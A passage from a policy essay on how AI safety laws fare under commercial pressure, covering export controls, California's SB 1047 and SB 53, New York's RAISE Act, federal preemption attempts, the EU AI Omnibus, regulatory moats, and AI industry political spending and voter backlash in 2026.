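| Selling a service that runs on the developer's computers | Give up the market | The revenue from that market |
| Publishing weights | Publish them from another country | Very little, once one copy is public |
| Training | Train in another country | Little, unless the rule is also a condition of sale |
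| Buying chips | Smuggle them, use them abroad, or make substitutes | A small number of manufacturers, and the number of chips needed |

Rules on selling a service are probably the hardest for a commercial developer to escape, because it wants to sell in the market that the regulator controls. A rule on training alone is easy to escape, as the Getty case suggests, because developers can train models equally well in most countries. A regulator can give a training rule much of the strength of a sales rule by making safe training a condition of sale. The AI Act does roughly this for the most advanced models, though a developer can still train and test whatever it likes if it never sells the result in Europe.

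Hardware controls matter most for developers that don't need foreign customers. Some chips get smuggled past the controls, but the new owner can't make more of them, as it could with a leaked model or a smuggled machine design. Each extra chip takes another purchase and another chance of getting caught. But one project may not need very many. Peter Barnett estimated that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000. Those chips went to many buyers, so probably none of them could have trained a leading model with smuggled chips alone, but a government determined to collect them in one place might have managed it.

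Better algorithms and Chinese-made chips will probably weaken the export controls further. The US government can also weaken them itself. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

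## Will lobbying wear down AI laws as competition wore down isolation?

A company that can't profitably break a law or escape it can still lobby legislators to change it. AI companies have done this openly since 2024, and have won a veto, many amendments and, in Europe, a long postponement. They have been much less successful at removing duties already in force. This matters for the usefulness argument, because a developer could drop its own precautions at any time, even after years of following them.

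### The veto of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. Its first version required developers to run safety tests before releasing their most powerful models, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The bill exempted a model from further duties if its developer could determine that it "lacks hazardous capabilities". Developers could release other models with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of hazardous use remained. Holding back a model for that reason would have been the kind of sacrifice that isolation would have required.

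Legislators softened the bill before passing it that August. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, describes several changes that Anthropic had recommended. The attorney general could no longer sue a developer for negligence before a catastrophe had happened, and companies no longer had to submit safety reports under penalty of perjury. Even so, the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, both opposed the bill.

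California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

That objection doesn't explain what Newsom did next. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and, for its main duties, only the largest companies. The two bills differ much more in what they cost developers. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, and SB 53 doesn't, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out. Newsom may have been persuaded by a report he had meanwhile commissioned from a group of experts, but Transformer's *California's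 latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says the experts mostly recommended what he had just vetoed, apart from liability.

Pessimists can fairly count SB 1047 as a win for commercial pressure. The bill had broad support in the legislature, but one official, the governor, was able to stop it with a veto.

### How SB 53 shrank

SB 53 got stronger at first. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee voted 9–0 to add independent audits and other requirements over technology companies' objections (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). The audits would have started only in 2030 because, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained, there were not yet enough AI auditors.

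Legislators then weakened the bill on 29 August and again on 5 September. The table compares the earlier drafts with the law Newsom signed, using details from the San Francisco Public Press and Transformer.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
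| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them | Report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if somebody is injured or killed |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in critical safety roles |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. The change on stolen weights is probably the worst, because a thief can remove the model's safety training, and the state would learn of the theft only after someone got hurt.

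It is hard to know how much of this was due to lobbying. The Assembly's appropriations committee decides in secret which bills advance, and nobody has taken credit for the edits. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, campaigners, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted which edit, his staff said they couldn't answer.

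New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and the maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

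Since these laws passed, both states have mostly added to them. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, and Hochul said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The same month, Newsom signed a law that stops employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people. Another new law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children sue if they are harmed.

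California also returned to audits with two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The bills don't appear to restore the annual audits deleted from SB 53. But they could make those audits easier to bring back by creating the auditing profession whose absence was the reason for waiting until 2030.

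### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike a state's law can ask Congress to pass a weaker one, because federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Lawyers call this preemption. One such law could undo SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law, even if all three state legislatures still supported them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. Such an order doesn't cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy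 Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them.

In the most serious attempt of 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill on 4 June to preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As of early December, Congress doesn't appear to have passed any form of preemption.

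Preemption doesn't necessarily weaken regulation. The June draft was stricter on audits than anything in SB 53. The effect depends on the national rule that replaces the state ones, and companies that ask for "one national standard" are often vague about what it would require. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

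If Congress overrode the state AI laws, the weakest replacement would be another voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that he described as self-policing (NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). If only this accord remained, the restrictions on developers would again be voluntary, as they were after the White House commitments of 2023.

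Lobbyists can also keep trying after several losses. If each attempt at preemption had an independent 15% chance of success, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded. But supporters of regulation can try again too. Wiener lost with SB 1047 and won with SB 53 a year later, and if Congress did preempt the states, a later Congress could reverse that. However, a model can't be recalled once its weights are public, so for the most dangerous systems even a temporary win for the lobbyists could have permanent effects.

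### The EU's AI Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. This was true, but a group of large European companies had also publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The rules were postponed by 16 months, not repealed, but the same companies now have another deadline to lobby against. If the standards are ready in late 2027 and legislators postpone the rules again, the official explanation will be much harder to believe.

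The Omnibus strengthened the Act elsewhere by adding a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. Legislators added it after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of these images. The Omnibus also did not delay the date on which the Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models, including the developers of the most powerful AI.

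This doesn't look like steady erosion. The high-risk rules would have imposed costs on thousands of businesses, many of them European, before anyone could identify a person the rules had protected. The image generators had identifiable victims, and hardly any respectable companies were willing to defend the generators. Usefulness influenced which rules legislators postponed, but so did the number of voters and businesses on each side.

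### Why a company may defend a rule it once opposed

Competition gives a company a reason to drop its voluntary precautions when its rivals don't bear the same cost. But once companies have paid to comply with a law, they can have a reason to keep it, because their competitors must pay too. If compliance burdens smaller competitors more, the law gives established firms an advantage known as a regulatory moat.

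Suppose a law requires every developer to run a safety department that costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million. The large company would rather not pay, but it may gain more than $10 million a year from the small company's difficulties.

A large company's position on a law can also change once it has paid to comply. Imagine that compliance costs the company $100 million to set up and $10 million a year afterwards, and that the law protects $30 million of its annual profit from new competitors. Over four years the law would cost it $140 million and bring in $120 million, so it lobbies against the bill. Once it has spent the $100 million, repeal would save it $40 million over the next four years but lose it $120 million in profit. The company should now defend the law, even though its views on safety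 haven't changed.

American power companies did something like this with limits on mercury pollution from coal plants. They had fought the limits, but in July 2018, when the Trump administration was reconsidering the legal basis for them, the industry's main associations asked it to leave them in place. Their members had by then spent more than $18 billion on complying. Repeal would not have returned the money and would have complicated recovering it from customers.

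This is a reason to expect a binding rule to become harder to remove after it takes effect, but it doesn't apply to voluntary precautions. Anthropic had spent heavily on the safeguards in its own policy, but that cost OpenAI nothing. The same reasoning suggests that a postponement does more damage than its length implies, because companies that haven't yet paid to comply have no reason to defend the rule.

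### Are AI safety laws a moat?

Critics use this argument against the laws themselves, saying that frontier developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz criticized SB 53 more carefully. Lima-Strong quotes him as welcoming its provisions for startups but warning that it risked "entrenching the biggest players" by regulating how developers build AI.

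These laws exempt small developers, which weakens the argument that they protect large companies from competition. By the San Francisco Public Press's count, only five companies met SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds when it was signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Those five have to publish a framework, while a startup with $50 million in revenue that hopes to overtake them does not.

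McCune's side could give a better answer than it usually does. Investors know that a startup that succeeds will eventually cross the thresholds. The law may also affect exempt companies indirectly. Transformer notes that courts could use large developers' safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care, so a small company might have to meet a standard that its richest competitors wrote for themselves. The EU's rules are more open than California's to the criticism that they burden small companies, because they have no general exemption for developers with low revenue. And if legislators later require licences before training, as some safety campaigners want, compliance could become expensive enough to keep newcomers out.

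Still, the companies haven't acted as though SB 53 favored them. Anthropic was the only one of the five to support it publicly before Newsom signed. Google took no position. OpenAI sent its letter asking for a way around the state's requirements. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed, but a few weeks earlier had launched a political fund to resist AI regulation in California. Trade associations that count some of these companies as members asked Newsom to veto the bill. During negotiations, legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold, which exempted smaller rivals, whereas incumbents trying to shield themselves from competition would have pushed to include them.

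Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It already had a safety framework, so complying with SB 53 took little extra work, and it sells to businesses that may value a reputation for caution. But it also asked for a weaker SB 1047, and its own proposal for transparency rules in July 2025 suggested exempting companies with less than about $100 million in revenue. Its conduct fits a sincere belief in modest regulation at least as well as it fits a plan to exclude startups. Both motives can also be present, and a law can be good even if a supporter profits from it.

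Anyone who wants AI laws to last faces a trade-off, because the rules that established companies are most likely to protect are also the ones for which the critics' charge would be most justified. A disclosure rule that costs $10 million is no real barrier to competitors, so established companies have little reason to fight its repeal. They might fiercely defend a strict licensing rule, which would be a formidable barrier.

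### What the money bought in 2026

Frontier developers and their backers then spent large sums on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

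The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not go towards elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

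This split is further evidence that such laws don't simply protect established companies from competition. SB 53 covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are established companies. If such laws mainly protected them, OpenAI's president would be funding the side that works against his own company's interests.

Leading the Future and Public First fought their most expensive contest over the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had punished Bores without securing the nomination for an opponent of regulation.

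After that, the AI networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In Leading the Future's largest effort in a close race, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

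Such spending can also serve to intimidate legislators. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, the model for the AI ones, get much of their influence from legislators' fear of them. A senator might quietly drop an amendment to avoid being targeted as Bores was. White's account suggests that this threat is now less convincing, at least from the crypto groups, because about half of their main network's spending went to candidates who lost. It doesn't show how many amendments legislators had already dropped.

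### Voters and data centres

Most of this money goes against public opinion. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Steven Byrnes predicted that attempts to slow AI by law would fail because voters and politicians like technology, but that prediction looks weaker than it did in 2022. Many of these people use AI every day, so people can evidently find a product useful and still want limits on the companies that make it.

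In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to decide key races. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is more than the $79 million that AI super PACs on both sides spent on congressional races.

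Newsweek also reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records in favour of accelerating AI. This is weak evidence without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. If 80% of all House Republicans did, one would expect 12 of any 15 chosen at random to have one. Republicans were also losing for other reasons, including the cost of living and Trump's unpopularity, and most of the Republicans that Public First supported lost too. People in the technology industry who deny that the results were a verdict on AI (Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*) are therefore partly right, though their view does not easily account for the results of 40 of the 41 ballot measures.

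Voters also rejected something fairly specific. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that people were angry about tax breaks for data centre builders while their own electricity and water bills rose. Someone who votes against a data centre for that reason may have no opinion about whether OpenAI should have to report a break-in. The anger could still slow the construction that frontier developers depend on, and it makes voting to weaken AI laws riskier for any politician.

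The main limitation of public pressure is that voters react to what they can see. A 2025 survey found that 70% of Californians wanted strong AI laws, yet the audit requirement was dropped from SB 53 that August without anybody having to defend the decision. By contrast, newspapers covered the ten-year moratorium for weeks, and it lost by 99 votes to 1.

### How weakening a law differs from dropping a practice

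Legislators have weakened AI rules in several ways, but the changes have mostly come before companies had to comply.

| Restraint | What happened to it | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Before it became law |
| SB 53 | Narrowed | In the final weeks before it passed |
| RAISE Act | Narrowed, with much lower fines | Before it took effect |
| State AI laws in general | Attempts at preemption, none of them successful in Congress | From May 2025 to December 2026 |
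| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Before they applied |
| EU list of banned uses | Strengthened | After the first bans had applied for more than a year |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Removed | After more than two years as company policy |

The pattern fits the moat argument, and also the fact that veto points make a law hard to undo as well as hard to pass. However, few AI rules have been in force for even two years, and the EU's experience with car emissions shows that legislators can relax rules that an industry has followed for much longer.

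Changing a law also takes longer than changing a company policy. The Omnibus took months of negotiation between the Commission, the Parliament and national governments, during which campaigners could read the proposals and object. Anthropic's rewrite took about a year of internal argument, by Karnofsky's account, but outsiders could respond only after the company had decided. Anthropic did publish the change with its reasons, while California's legislators did not do the same for their edits to SB 53.

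A government can also weaken a law without changing its text, by giving the regulator too few people to enforce it. If the EU's AI Office lost half its inspectors and its chance of catching a violation halved as a result, the expected fine would fall as much as if legislators had cut the maximum from 3% of turnover to 1.5%. Companies would have to lobby for the lower maximum in public, and newspapers would report it. A hiring freeze might get no attention until something went wrong, so it is the government action most like a developer quietly dropping a precaution.
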